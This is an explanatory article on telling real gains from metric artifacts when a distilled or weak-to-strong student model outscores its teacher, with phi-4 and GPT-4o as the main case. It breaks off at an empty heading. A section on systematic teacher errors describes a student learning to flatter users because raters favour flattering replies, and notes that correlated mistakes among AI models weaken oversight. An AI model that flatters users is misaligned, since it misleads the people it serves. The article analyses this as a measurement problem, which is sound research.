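# Telling real improvement from metric artifacts when a trained model appears to surpass its teacher

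## What it means for a student to surpass its teacher

Language models learn much of their behaviour from people and other models. A developer may have a large model answer millions of questions and then train a smaller model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Or it may pay people to label data, rank replies or write good answers. The person or model that supplies this material is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Developers often report students that outscore their teachers, even though one might expect a student to be an imperfect copy. Some of these reports describe a real improvement.

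In other cases the student scores higher without being any better. The grading rule may favour a model that declines hard questions, a judge may prefer long answers, or the developer may have compared the best of many student versions with one hasty run of the teacher. A score difference caused by the measurement method is called a metric artifact. Artifacts matter especially in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers want models to be more honest and less harmful than the people and models that taught them, but they have no ready set of correct answers for grading honesty.

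Comparing a student with its teacher requires a standard other than the teacher's own answers. If the teacher's labels serve as the answer key, the teacher scores 100% by definition, and the student is marked wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the teacher got wrong. The reference standard is the source of correct answers used to score both models. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a set of 4,326 short factual questions whose reference answers are supported by sources from two independent AI trainers, people OpenAI hired to research and write the questions. For a robot in a simulated kitchen, the standard can be a program that checks whether the heated apple is on the side table. Where no such check exists, researchers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs. An AI judge is a substitute for a reference standard, and its verdicts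 are doubtful when it is also the teacher.

### Who the teacher is

The most common claim today is that a model beats the model that generated its training signal. *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Gemma model trained to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. The student attempted the tasks itself, and training moved each of its decisions toward the choices of a much larger, 31-billion-parameter teacher. The student solved 16.5% of the tasks at the start, 82.8% at its peak and 73.7% at the end of training, while the teacher solved 68.9%. Some students have several teachers. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports a student that outperforms the specialist models whose skills the researchers merged into it. Researchers who make such a claim should state whether the student beats each specialist in that specialist's field or only the specialists'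 average.

When the teachers are human, what it means to surpass them depends on what they did. A model trained on radiologists' labels for scans surpasses the radiologists if it agrees with later biopsies more often than they do. But people can often recognise a good essay that they could not have written. A model that writes better essays than the people who ranked its drafts has surpassed them at writing, although they taught it judgment. Human demonstrators are a more natural comparison because they perform the same task as the model, so both can be measured against one reference standard.

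The teacher can also be weaker than the student from the start. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that a GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model can recover a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. They used this setup to model a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Surpassing the teacher is an easy test here because the student was already the more capable model. A harder test is to compare the student with the same model trained on correct labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that earlier students surpassed their weak teachers but fell short of that standard. Its new method, which trains the student only on the weak labels that are likely to be correct, nearly closes the remaining gap in general knowledge, mathematics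 and chess puzzles. Researchers often express such results as the performance gap recovered, a fraction that depends heavily on the choice of baselines.

### Writing the claim so that someone can test it

"The student is better than its teacher" is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies the property being compared, the tasks used to measure it, the version of the teacher, and the scoring rule. The example in the rest of this section is phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in December 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its teacher. One testable claim would be that phi-4 picks the correct option more often than the August 2024 release of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, when both models get the same prompt, answer each question once, and receive no credit for an answer in the wrong format.

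The release date matters because a teacher's scores can change between releases. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public test kit with a table of results, lists three 2024 releases of GPT-4o. Their GPQA scores are 49.9 (May), 53.1 (August) and 46.0 (November), and their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, range from 68.5 to 76.6. A student that scored 50 on GPQA would beat the May and November releases but lose to the August one.

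The effort allowed to each model matters as much, since a teacher can answer once or make many attempts and choose among them. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), the distilled student's accuracy on a single attempt was lower than the share of problems the same student had solved at least once over many attempts before distillation. This held in all 27 combinations of training route, model size and benchmark. A comparison that gives one model many attempts and the other only one can therefore easily rank them wrongly. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to phi-4 that learned from OpenAI's o3-mini. On AIME 2025, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the stronger variant of the student averaged 78.0% on single attempts, against 82.5% for o3-mini at its high setting. With many answers sampled in parallel, the student passed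 the teacher's baseline accuracy. Both results are correct, but only the single-attempt comparison gives the two models the same number of attempts.

For human teachers, the corresponding choice is between one annotator working to a quota and a panel of experts with time and reference books. A student may well beat the annotator but lose to the panel. The right comparison depends on the purpose of the claim. A company that wants to replace the annotator only needs to compare the model with the annotator, but anyone who claims the model surpasses human judgment needs to compare it with the panel.

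### What a score difference contains

Once the claim is specific, a test produces a number: the student's score minus the teacher's. That number has several ingredients.

observed difference = difference in the property + difference in how the test scores the two + selection effects + chance

The claim is about the difference in the property. The scoring term covers anything in the grading that treats equally good answers from the two models differently, such as a format rule that one model keeps breaking. Selection effects come from choices influenced by the results, such as which version of the student to report or which benchmarks to include in the abstract. Chance covers the variation that would appear if the same models retook the test or answered another sample of similar questions. Nobody observes the four terms separately, so an assessor estimates them by changing one thing at a time,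 for example by grading the same answers under a second rule.

The scoring, selection and chance terms can each be positive or negative. Suppose a student leads its teacher by 5 points. Its property term could be 0, with scoring adding 4 points and selection adding 1. It could also be 9, with scoring subtracting 3, selection adding 1 and chance subtracting 2. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the scores alone. Finding an artifact therefore does not refute a claim of improvement, because the artifact may have been hiding part of a real gain.

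A footnote in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the scoring term can get. They ran Meta's Llama-3.3 70B through OpenAI's test kit and got 66.3 on MATH, where Meta reports 77. They suspect the lower score comes from the kit's strict format requirement, which Llama models have particular trouble following. GPT-4o scored 74.6 on the same test, so Llama trails it by 8.3 points using the kit's score but leads it by 2.4 using Meta's. Meta's set-up may differ in other ways, so formatting may not explain all of the 10.7-point gap, but the example shows that a scoring rule can reverse a ranking.

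The way a test is scored distorts the gap between two models only if it affects their scores unequally. ArenaHard, a test of chat replies, uses an AI judge. When Abdin and colleagues changed the judge in 2025, phi-4 fell from 75.4 to 68.1 and GPT-4o from 75.6 to 69.0, though neither model had changed. The gap between them grew only from 0.2 to 0.9 points. Comparing phi-4's new score with GPT-4o's old one would have shown a 7.5-point deficit, most of it caused by the change of judge.

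Selection is harder to see, because a published table rarely lists the versions that the developer discarded. In the ALFWorld experiment, the student leads by 13.9 points at its peak and by 4.8 at the end of training. Zhong and colleagues trace the decline to a real change in the student: continued imitation gradually removes successful choices that the teacher disfavours. So the peak model probably is better than the final one. But choosing the checkpoint (a version saved during training) with the highest test score also favours lucky scores, so a fair estimate of the peak model's performance has to come from tasks that played no part in the choice. The same researchers also kept only task types on which the teacher beat the untrained student, since distillation would otherwise make little sense. If that selection biases the comparison, it does so in the teacher's favour.

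The research group Epoch AI estimates that chance variation gives its GPQA Diamond scores a standard error of around 2 to 3 points per model. If two models each have a standard error of 2.5 points and the errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

### The case of phi-4

Microsoft built phi-4 largely on synthetic data, which is text that language models write for training purposes. GPT-4o supplied examples, wrote some of the replies for preference training, and judged which of two replies was better. In their abstract Abdin and colleagues write that phi-4 "substantially *surpasses* its teacher model on STEM-focused QA capabilities", that is, on answering questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They also publish the scores on which the claim rests:

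| Test | What it covers | phi-4 | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 80.4 | 74.6 | +5.8 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 56.1 | 50.6 | +5.5 |
| ArenaHard | chat replies, graded by an AI judge | 75.4 | 75.6 | −0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions, many subjects | 70.4 | 73.0 | −2.6 |
| MMLU | exam questions, many subjects | 84.8 | 88.1 | −3.3 |
| HumanEval+ | programming, with stricter checks | 82.8 | 88.0 | −5.2 |
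| DROP | reading comprehension | 75.5 | 80.9 | −5.4 |
| HumanEval | programming | 82.6 | 90.6 | −8.0 |
| MGSM | school mathematics in several languages | 80.6 | 90.4 | −9.8 |
| LiveBench | mixed recent questions | 47.6 | 57.6 | −10.0 |
| PhiBench | Microsoft's internal test | 56.2 | 72.4 | −16.2 |
| IFEval | instructions that a program can check | 63.0 | 84.8 | −21.8 |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 3.0 | 39.4 | −36.4 |

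In the table, the student, phi-4, leads its teacher on only two of thirteen tests, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics. Even "STEM-focused" is too broad a description of this lead, since phi-4 trails by almost 10 points on multilingual school mathematics.

The 5.5-point GPQA lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Against the three GPT-4o releases in OpenAI's table, it would be 6.2, 3.0 or 10.1 points. Independent runs by Epoch AI put both the May and August releases at 49%, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, which suggests that some of the gap between those two in OpenAI's table comes from chance and set-up. The lead is only about 1.6 times the 3.5-point standard error of a difference, below the usual threshold of 2, so "substantially" is too strong on GPQA alone. The claim is also about 2024, and by 2025 Epoch AI was listing GPT-5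 at around 85% on the same questions.

The MATH lead also holds against all three releases, by at least 3.8 points. But MATH problems may have leaked into the training data, and the strict format rule may have lowered GPT-4o's score more than phi-4's. To address leakage, Abdin and colleagues used the AMC-10 and AMC-12, American school competitions whose November 2024 questions came out after they had collected all their training data. The four tests contain 78 distinct questions. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, so on a 25-question test, leaving everything blank scores 37.5 out of 150 and guessing at random averages 30. Maginative's *Phi-4*, a trade-press article, gives phi-4's average as 91.8, just ahead of Google's much larger Gemini Pro 1.5 at 89.8.

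Leaked answers cannot explain phi-4's AMC score. Formatting is also an unlikely explanation, because every model often failed to mark its final answer as instructed and the team gave credit for correct solutions anyway. The team discloses that it chose among three final candidate models before measuring the chosen model's AMC score but after seeing the scores of the other two. All three averaged above 89, so the choice can have added little. The exam is therefore good evidence that phi-4's skill at competition mathematics is genuine, but it contains no science questions, so it doesn't directly support the GPQA result.

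The benchmarks where phi-4 trails GPT-4o need the same scrutiny as those where it leads. Abdin and colleagues accept the IFEval gap as a real weakness in following instructions, and because a program checks the responses, the score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. They object to SimpleQA's scoring because they trained phi-4 to admit when it doesn't know an answer, and the score doesn't reward that. But by their own estimate, small models know only 5 to 10% of the answers, so most of the gap to GPT-4o would remain under any fair scoring rule. PhiBench is the strongest evidence of a real deficit. The team used it to choose data mixtures and training settings, which should favor phi-4 if it favors any model, yet GPT-4o still leads by 16 points.

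The teacher can also change from one model to the next. In April 2025 the stronger successor model scored 84.9 on IFEval, above the 81.8 that Abdin and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, its predecessor's teacher. Its own teacher, o3-mini, scored 91.5.

None of these scores shows that GPT-4o's teaching produced Phi-4's lead. Phi-4 also learned from web pages, books and code. After the first stage of fine-tuning, which used selected example answers, it scored 47.3 on GPQA, below GPT-4o's 50.6. It moved ahead only after preference training, part of which used questions with known correct answers, a more reliable source than GPT-4o.

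## How a student can really exceed its teacher

Phi-4's scores could not show what caused its lead over GPT-4o. Finding the cause of such a lead requires knowing how a student can exceed its teacher. Researchers have identified several ways. Each works only under certain conditions and leaves traces in the results, such as which questions the student gains on or when in training the gain appears. An assessor can look for these traces and doubt a claim that lacks them.

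### Averaging out random errors

Suppose a teacher answers four-option questions by picking at random 40% of the time and giving the correct answer otherwise. A quarter of its random picks are correct, so it is right 70% of the time and chooses each wrong option 10% of the time. A student that learns these proportions and always gives the most probable answer scores 100%.

Language models draw their answers at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely answers. At temperature 1, the student reproduces the teacher's proportions and scores 70%. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the score to 94%. Near 0, the score reaches 100%.

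In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a general model of this effect. Several experts label the data, and the student learns the average of their answer probabilities. At temperature 1, the student's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert. At a low temperature it can, if the answers with the highest average probability are better than the best expert's answers. A single expert is enough if its errors are random, as in the example above. With several experts, lowering the temperature amounts to a majority vote. If three teachers answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 70% of the time, all three are right on 34.3% of questions and exactly two on 44.1%, so the vote is right on 78.4%. If the three make identical errors, the vote is right on only 70%.

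To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on written records of human chess games, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500 depending on the model. The models received neither a board nor the rules. Each played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The uncertainty in Stockfish's ratings, roughly 45 to 60 points, is too small to explain leads of about 500 and 200 points.

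The details fit the proposed cause. The lead depended on a low temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this pattern if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and blunder in different ways at critical moments.

The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the moves in its training games varied less than those in the lower-rated games. But a limit on how well such a small model can play from move records would also explain the failure, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers claim only that their models remove human errors, and they see no evidence that the models found solutions a human expert could not devise.

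When the teacher is a language model, one can easily check whether averaging explains the student's lead by sampling many answers to each question from the teacher and taking the most common one. If it does, the teacher's most common answers should close most of the gap, and the student's lead should come from questions on which the teacher's answers vary. Averaging a single teacher's answers cannot explain a correct student answer where that teacher gives the same wrong answer every time.

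### Combining the skills of several teachers

A student with many teachers can also learn different things from each. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this with a network of invented facts, which no pretrained model could already know. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts, held false beliefs about others, and wrote short texts to train a language model. In the simplest version, the experts' errors were independent, so averaging across experts was enough for the student to surpass them. A student trained on texts from 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

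People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, which makes a majority vote fail. The student can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of the material about it, which Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. For example, a lawyer might be right on 90% of law questions and 30% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer the reverse. On a test split evenly between the subjects, both score 60%. If each writes 90% of the material on their own subject, a student that reproduces the mixture scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% on both subjects. If each writes half the material on both subjects, the student scores 60%, no better than either teacher.

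This student beats both teachers overall but is still worse than the lawyer at law. In the experiments, students came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew.

Answering a question that no teacher could answer is harder. One expert may know where a person was born and another may know who governs that town, but neither can say who governs the person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge. Its accuracy on two-step questions that combined different experts' knowledge was 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guessing shortcut. More varied wording in the training texts raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%, but some expert could then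 answer each step, so the task became one of selection.

These experiments show that the routes exist, but because they use invented facts and template sentences, they can't show how much each route contributes in a real model. If a student correctly answered questions that every teacher gets wrong, and the teachers together knew all the parts of the answers, that would be evidence that the student had combined their knowledge.

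### Drawing out what pretraining already taught

Sometimes the student already knows more than the teacher before it trains on the teacher's labels. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and gains knowledge that it doesn't automatically apply to a given task. Getting the model to use that knowledge is called elicitation. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate what the task is, which they can do even when many of them are wrong. This is the usual explanation of why a strong student can exceed a weak teacher in weak-to-strong training.

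Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how large such a gain must be in one setting. The task is to predict a number, and every error is an average squared difference. The misfit is the difference between the trained student and its teacher. Then:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

So the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. Suppose the teacher's error is 8, and 5 of that comes from a quirk the student cannot reproduce. After training, the student still disagrees with the teacher by 5, so its own error is at most 3.

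The proof treats each possible predictor as a point in space. Training moves the student to the reachable point closest to the teacher. If the reachable set contains the true answer and is convex (any mixture of two reachable predictors is also reachable), then by a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the student ends up closer to the truth than the teacher is.

This result assumes squared error, a convex set, and a student able to represent the truth. The convexity condition holds when developers train only a final linear layer on top of a fixed model, but not generally when they train the whole network. Charikar and colleagues also proved a looser version for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees limited data. The theorems do not cover classification, which includes most questions with right and wrong answers.

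In their experiments on simulated data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain closely tracked the misfit. On one molecular dataset, they trained a student from each of eight teachers and picked the student with the lowest value of teacher error minus misfit, which was also the best student. But that value was 0.90 and the student's measured error was 1.07, so the formula overstated the gain.

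*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to other measures of error and connects it to averaging. A gain is more likely when the student approximates the teacher's average prediction, which in effect removes the chance quirks of the particular teacher it learned from.

Disagreement with the teacher is not in itself a sign of improvement. Charikar and colleagues also reversed the roles, so that the better model taught the worse one, and the misfit then matched how much accuracy the student lost. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a student that learns the closest predictor in a linear set:

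gain = teacher error the student can't represent − error the student would have even with correct labels

If a quirk that the student can't represent adds 5 to the teacher's error, and the student's own unavoidable error is 2, the student improves on its teacher by 3. If the unavoidable error is 6, the student is worse than its teacher by 1. Li and Cai also constructed two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' answers and the trained students are all identical, but the correct answers differ. The student is better than its teacher by 3 in one situation and worse by 1 in the other. No analysis of the models' outputs can distinguish the two situations without a reference standard.

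If elicitation is the cause, the gain should depend on how much pretraining the student has had. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 154 versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. Models with about a billion parameters taught them to judge which replies were more helpful or more harmless. Early versions, including about the first 15 of Pythia's, did not exceed the teacher. Later versions did, and performance then levelled off.

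The gain was also larger when a linear classifier could better read the relevant concept from the model's internal activity. For Pythia on harmlessness, how well the classifier did this accounted for about 90% of the variation in the gain. Some of that correlation follows from the setup, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of fixed models. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that students can exceed their teachers without pretraining in some theoretical settings.

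Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain why elicitation can take few examples. They model a concept as a direction in a high-dimensional space and assume that pretraining has already narrowed the search to a subspace of *s* dimensions. The number of examples needed to find the direction by training on the weak teacher's outputs then grows roughly as *s* to the power 1.5, however large the full space is. If pretraining makes the subspace four times smaller, training needs about one-eighth as many examples. A skill that appears after very few labels is therefore a sign of elicitation, while one that needs a lot of new data looks more like teaching.

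Besides pretraining, a teacher's correct labels can also let a student use more of the data than the teacher can. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses pictures that contain an easy clue, a hard clue or both. The simple teacher can use only easy clues and guesses when a picture has none. But it correctly labels pictures with both clues, and the student learns from those what the hard clue means, so it can then classify pictures with only the hard clue. In the paper's simulation, 30% of pictures had only hard clues, so a teacher guessing on those should score about 85%, and it scored 85.1%.

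The student's accuracy depended on the number of labels and the length of training. With 75 labels, it memorised the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, and ended close to the teacher's accuracy. With 2,000, it also memorised them but was more accurate than the teacher on new pictures, which is called benign overfitting. With 20,000, it became almost perfect early on, then lost accuracy as it continued to fit the teacher's mistakes. A test on altered images of handwritten digits showed a similar rise and fall. The student was 1.4 points below the teacher with 500 labels, 2.4 points above with 1,000 and 0.7 points above with 2,500. These results varied by up to 4 points between runs, so they only weakly support the pattern.

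More teacher labels can make a student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that a student with exactly the teacher's capacity, trained by the same rule until it fits perfectly, can exceed the teacher when the number of labels is in an intermediate range. Below that range the labels carry too little information, and above it the student can copy the teacher's noise. The paper cites a 2025 finding by Busbridge and colleagues that gains in real language models also vanish beyond some number of teacher labels. A gain that rises and then fades with more labels or longer training is therefore a typical sign of filtering, which a test at a single point in training can miss.

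### Adding the teacher's knowledge to the student's

A teacher that is weaker overall may still have knowledge the student lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of this knowledge from that of elicitation. The study paired four weak teachers with three stronger students on 15 language tasks. For each pair, the researchers also trained the student on correct labels to see what it could do when fully elicited. They then sorted the test questions by whether the teacher and this elicited model got them right.

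On questions that the teacher got wrong and the elicited model got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels answered 71.9% correctly. Those correct answers came from the student's own knowledge. On questions that the teacher got right and the elicited model got wrong, the student answered 42.2% correctly, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher.

The two groups differ greatly in size. On average the teacher scored 79.2%, the student trained on its labels 82.5% and the elicited model 86.3%, and either the teacher or the elicited model was right on 89.2% of questions. From these averages one can work out the share of questions in each group:

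| | Elicited model right | Elicited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 76.3% of questions | 2.9% of questions; student right on 42.2% |
| Teacher wrong | 10.0% of questions; student right on 71.9% | 10.8% of questions |

Elicitation therefore accounts for about 7.2 points of the student's score, and the teacher's extra knowledge for only about 1.2. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages across tasks and model pairs. The student gained at least 7 points on questions its teacher got wrong but leads by only 3.3 overall, so it must have lost roughly 4 points on questions its teacher got right. For a safety property, those losses may matter more than the net gain.

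Some of the 42.2% may be luck, since two training runs of the same model don't fail on exactly the same questions. The bottom-right group is a control for this. Neither the teacher nor the elicited model got those questions right, so the student's accuracy there suggests how often it succeeds without either source of knowledge.

Goel and colleagues also measured how similar the two models' mistakes were before training. The less similar the mistakes were, the more the student improved over its own starting score (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85). The correlation shrank to −0.35 after they accounted for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. Different mistakes therefore help, but much of the raw correlation arises because a student has more to gain from a teacher that is more accurate than itself.

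The household-task experiment by Zhong and colleagues shows the same combination with a much larger teacher. In their simplified account, a task needs two correct decisions, and the teacher makes each with probability 0.83, so it succeeds 68.9% of the time. The student starts at 0.99 on one decision and 0.10 on the other, so it succeeds 9.9% of the time. Training raises the low probability quickly and lowers the high one slowly, so for a while both are high and the student succeeds 82% of the time. With more training, its success rate falls back to the teacher's level.

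The task results fit this account. At their peak, the students from two model families each solved 57.4% of the tasks their teachers usually failed, compared with 16.0% and 4.7% for the teachers. The students still solved over 93% of the tasks their teachers usually solved. Their later decline was mainly on tasks where the teacher was unreliable. Of 25 tasks that one student solved at its peak but failed by the end, 23 involved a decisive action to which the teacher assigned a low probability.

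### Feedback from outcomes

A student can also learn from the results of its own attempts, such as whether it won a chess game, whether its program passed the tests, or whether its answer to a math problem matched the known solution. Training can then make successful attempts more likely, including ones the teacher would not have made. The teacher's ability no longer limits the student, because the information about what is correct comes from these results. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and, as Zhang and colleagues note, far surpassed earlier champion programs such as Stockfish.

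*Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) directly compares imitation with outcome feedback. Frontier AI models built a set of programming problems for a smaller coding model. Imitating their solutions lowered the student's score on held-out competition problems from 5.9% to 2.9%. Rewarding the student for programs that passed the checks on the same set of problems raised the score to 7.4%, and a longer run peaked at 8.8% before falling back to 7.4%. These percentages match 4, 2, 5 and 6 problems solved out of 68. If the test was that small, the scores differ by only a few problems. The results also compare the student with its earlier self, so they don't show that it surpassed its teachers.

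Zhong and colleagues' method for preventing the late decline provides stronger evidence, because they did measure the teachers. When an attempt succeeds, the method stops the teacher from discouraging the choices that led to it and keeps those choices from becoming too unlikely. Everywhere else, the student still learns from the teacher. The only added information is whether each attempt succeeded. In all six combinations of model family and task set, the final student beat the best intermediate student from ordinary training, and its largest lead over a teacher was 20.0 points.

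To test whether outcomes caused a gain, a developer can remove the outcome signal and keep everything else the same. This matters because a student that learned from both a teacher and an answer key, as phi-4 did, has not shown that it can surpass its teacher with the teacher's supervision alone. The gain should also be largest on what the checks measure, and a program that passes its tests may still be badly written or unsafe.

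### When the teacher's errors are systematic

Averaging fails when raters tend to make the same error. Suppose human raters compare an accurate reply with a flattering one, and each prefers the flattering one 60% of the time. A student that learns these proportions and then follows the majority preference will flatter every time, which makes it worse than the individual raters. Adding independent raters makes the majority less accurate. A majority of three chooses flattery 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

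Theoretical work on weak-to-strong training points to the same limit. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student filters out the teacher's random variation, but the teacher's blind spots limit how well the student can perform. Yao and colleagues derived an error bound that includes a term for the teacher's systematic bias. Training on more of the teacher's labels doesn't remove this term, and doubling the bias quadruples it. Such biases are common in practice. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) gives the example of misleading patterns tied to demographic groups or to how the data were collected.

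In the misfit theory, a teacher's systematic error disappears if the student cannot represent it. Flattery is unlikely to disappear, because agreeing with the user is a simple rule with many examples in human writing, and a capable model should learn it easily. If this inference from the theory is right, a stronger student could copy such a bias more faithfully than a weaker one.

In the experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, strong students exceeded their weak teachers on alignment tasks. Yao and colleagues scored both models against existing preference labels, so if the people or models behind those labels favored flattery, the test counted flattery as correct. The students overcame their teachers' errors in predicting the labels, but the test could not detect any bias in the labels themselves.

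Adding more teachers helps only if their biases differ. Li and Cai show that disagreements between teachers reveal how their errors differ but not the error they all share. That shared error may be growing among AI teachers. Across 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when different developers built them. Skill selection could still help if raters who resist flattery supplied most of the labels in cases where flattery is tempting, but someone would first have to identify those raters. Outcome feedback works when the user's mistaken claim has a known correct answer, but it helps much less when the user asks whether a poem is good.

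## Choosing what to compare the student with

A student can outscore its teacher without having learned anything from it. The student may have been the better model before training, the teacher may have worked from a poor prompt, or training may have taught the student little more than the answer format. A developer can test each explanation by scoring one more model on the same questions.

| Compare the student with | Explanation this tests |
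|---|---|
| the same model before training, with a good prompt | The student could already do the task. |
| the teacher, with equal prompting, attempts and computing | The test put the teacher at a disadvantage. |
| the same model trained on correct labels | The student's own limits, and not the teacher's errors, hold its score down. |
| the same model trained on shuffled or random labels | Any training on these questions would have helped. |

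### The untrained student

An untrained student needs a prompt that explains the task and the answer format, preferably with a few solved examples (few-shot prompting). Without such a prompt, its score understates its ability, and the measured gain from training includes improvement that a better prompt would have produced with almost no effort.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found this problem in most of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The papers reported scores for the starting models that were well below those published by the models' developer or independent testers. One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, 500 problems from MATH. The model gained 28.8 points when rewarded for correct answers and 21.4 points when rewarded at random.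 The paper put the starting score at about 49%, but other groups measured about 64%. Measured from 64%, the gains would be about 14 and 6 points.

This recalculation assumes that the trained models' scores are accurate. In the comments on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a forum version of the critique, a reader objected that a better test setup might add 15 points to the trained models' scores too, which would leave the gains unchanged. The critics agreed that someone should ideally retest every model in one setup, but as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The critique therefore makes the gains uncertain but does not show that they are absent.

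### The teacher at its best

A fair comparison gives the student and teacher the same prompt, number of attempts, limit on reasoning length and rule for reading answers. If the student may only have averaged out the teacher's random errors, the fair comparison is with the teacher's majority vote over repeated attempts. The student has also usually been adapted to the task by training, while the teacher has only the test prompt. Adding solved examples to the teacher's prompt reduces this advantage, and fine-tuning a copy of the teacher on the student's training material reduces it further.

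*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.11% on six benchmarks, compared with 73.82% for its 30-billion-parameter teacher, with one attempt per problem. The same student model trained by ordinary distillation, with the same number of practice attempts and the same limit on response length, averaged 10.37 points less and stayed below the teacher. Extra practice therefore does not explain why the new method works better. The student's lead over the teacher is only 2.29 points, however, and a vote among several of the teacher's answers might erase it.

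*LoOPSD* (2026) goes further in matching conditions. Its teacher is the student's own model, looped so that it repeats part of its computation. The paper compares the original model, the first teacher and the final student on school mathematics problems at six limits on reasoning length. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the student did best at all six, so the result does not depend on a limit that happened to suit it. But training could run for several rounds, and the comparison includes only the teacher from the start of the first round, so it does not show whether the final student also beats the last teacher.

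### Random and shuffled labels

Training changes a model even when the labels carry no information, because the student sees many questions like those in the test and practises the answer format. To measure this effect, a developer can shuffle the teacher's labels among the questions and train a second student on the result. The second student gets the same questions, the same number of each label and the same amount of training. If it improves as much as the first student, the teacher's knowledge of individual questions did not cause the gain.

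Random rewards are the equivalent control in reinforcement learning. In the scores from *Spurious Rewards*, they produced about three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the ensuing debate, notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and that the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. It lists three competing explanations:

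- The training algorithm may amplify the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 3.8%.
- A model that is already fairly accurate produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the second explanation with newly generated calculation problems. The Qwen model improved steadily under correct rewards, but training with random ones was unstable and inconsistent. Leaked questions cannot be the full explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the text of every training question with random word fragments and assigned the rewards at random. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a math problem and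 show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the accuracy of a version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to 68.5%. Accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% when the prompts contained only random fragments, so an instruction and an answer format were enough to bring out a skill the model already had.

In a related experiment by Mao and colleagues, another version of the model rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A developer who trains only one student on random labels could easily overestimate or underestimate the gain from such training.

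The control also needs the same training schedule as the student it checks. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) adapted models that read recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Runs with correct labels could last 20 passes through the data, while runs with scrambled labels could last only 10, and the two had different rules for stopping early. On one task, the average score was 0.8397 with correct labels and 0.8392 with scrambled ones. Because the schedules differed, the paper treats this near-tie as a lack of evidence that correct labels helped, not as proof that they made no difference.

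### The weak-to-strong experiments of 2023

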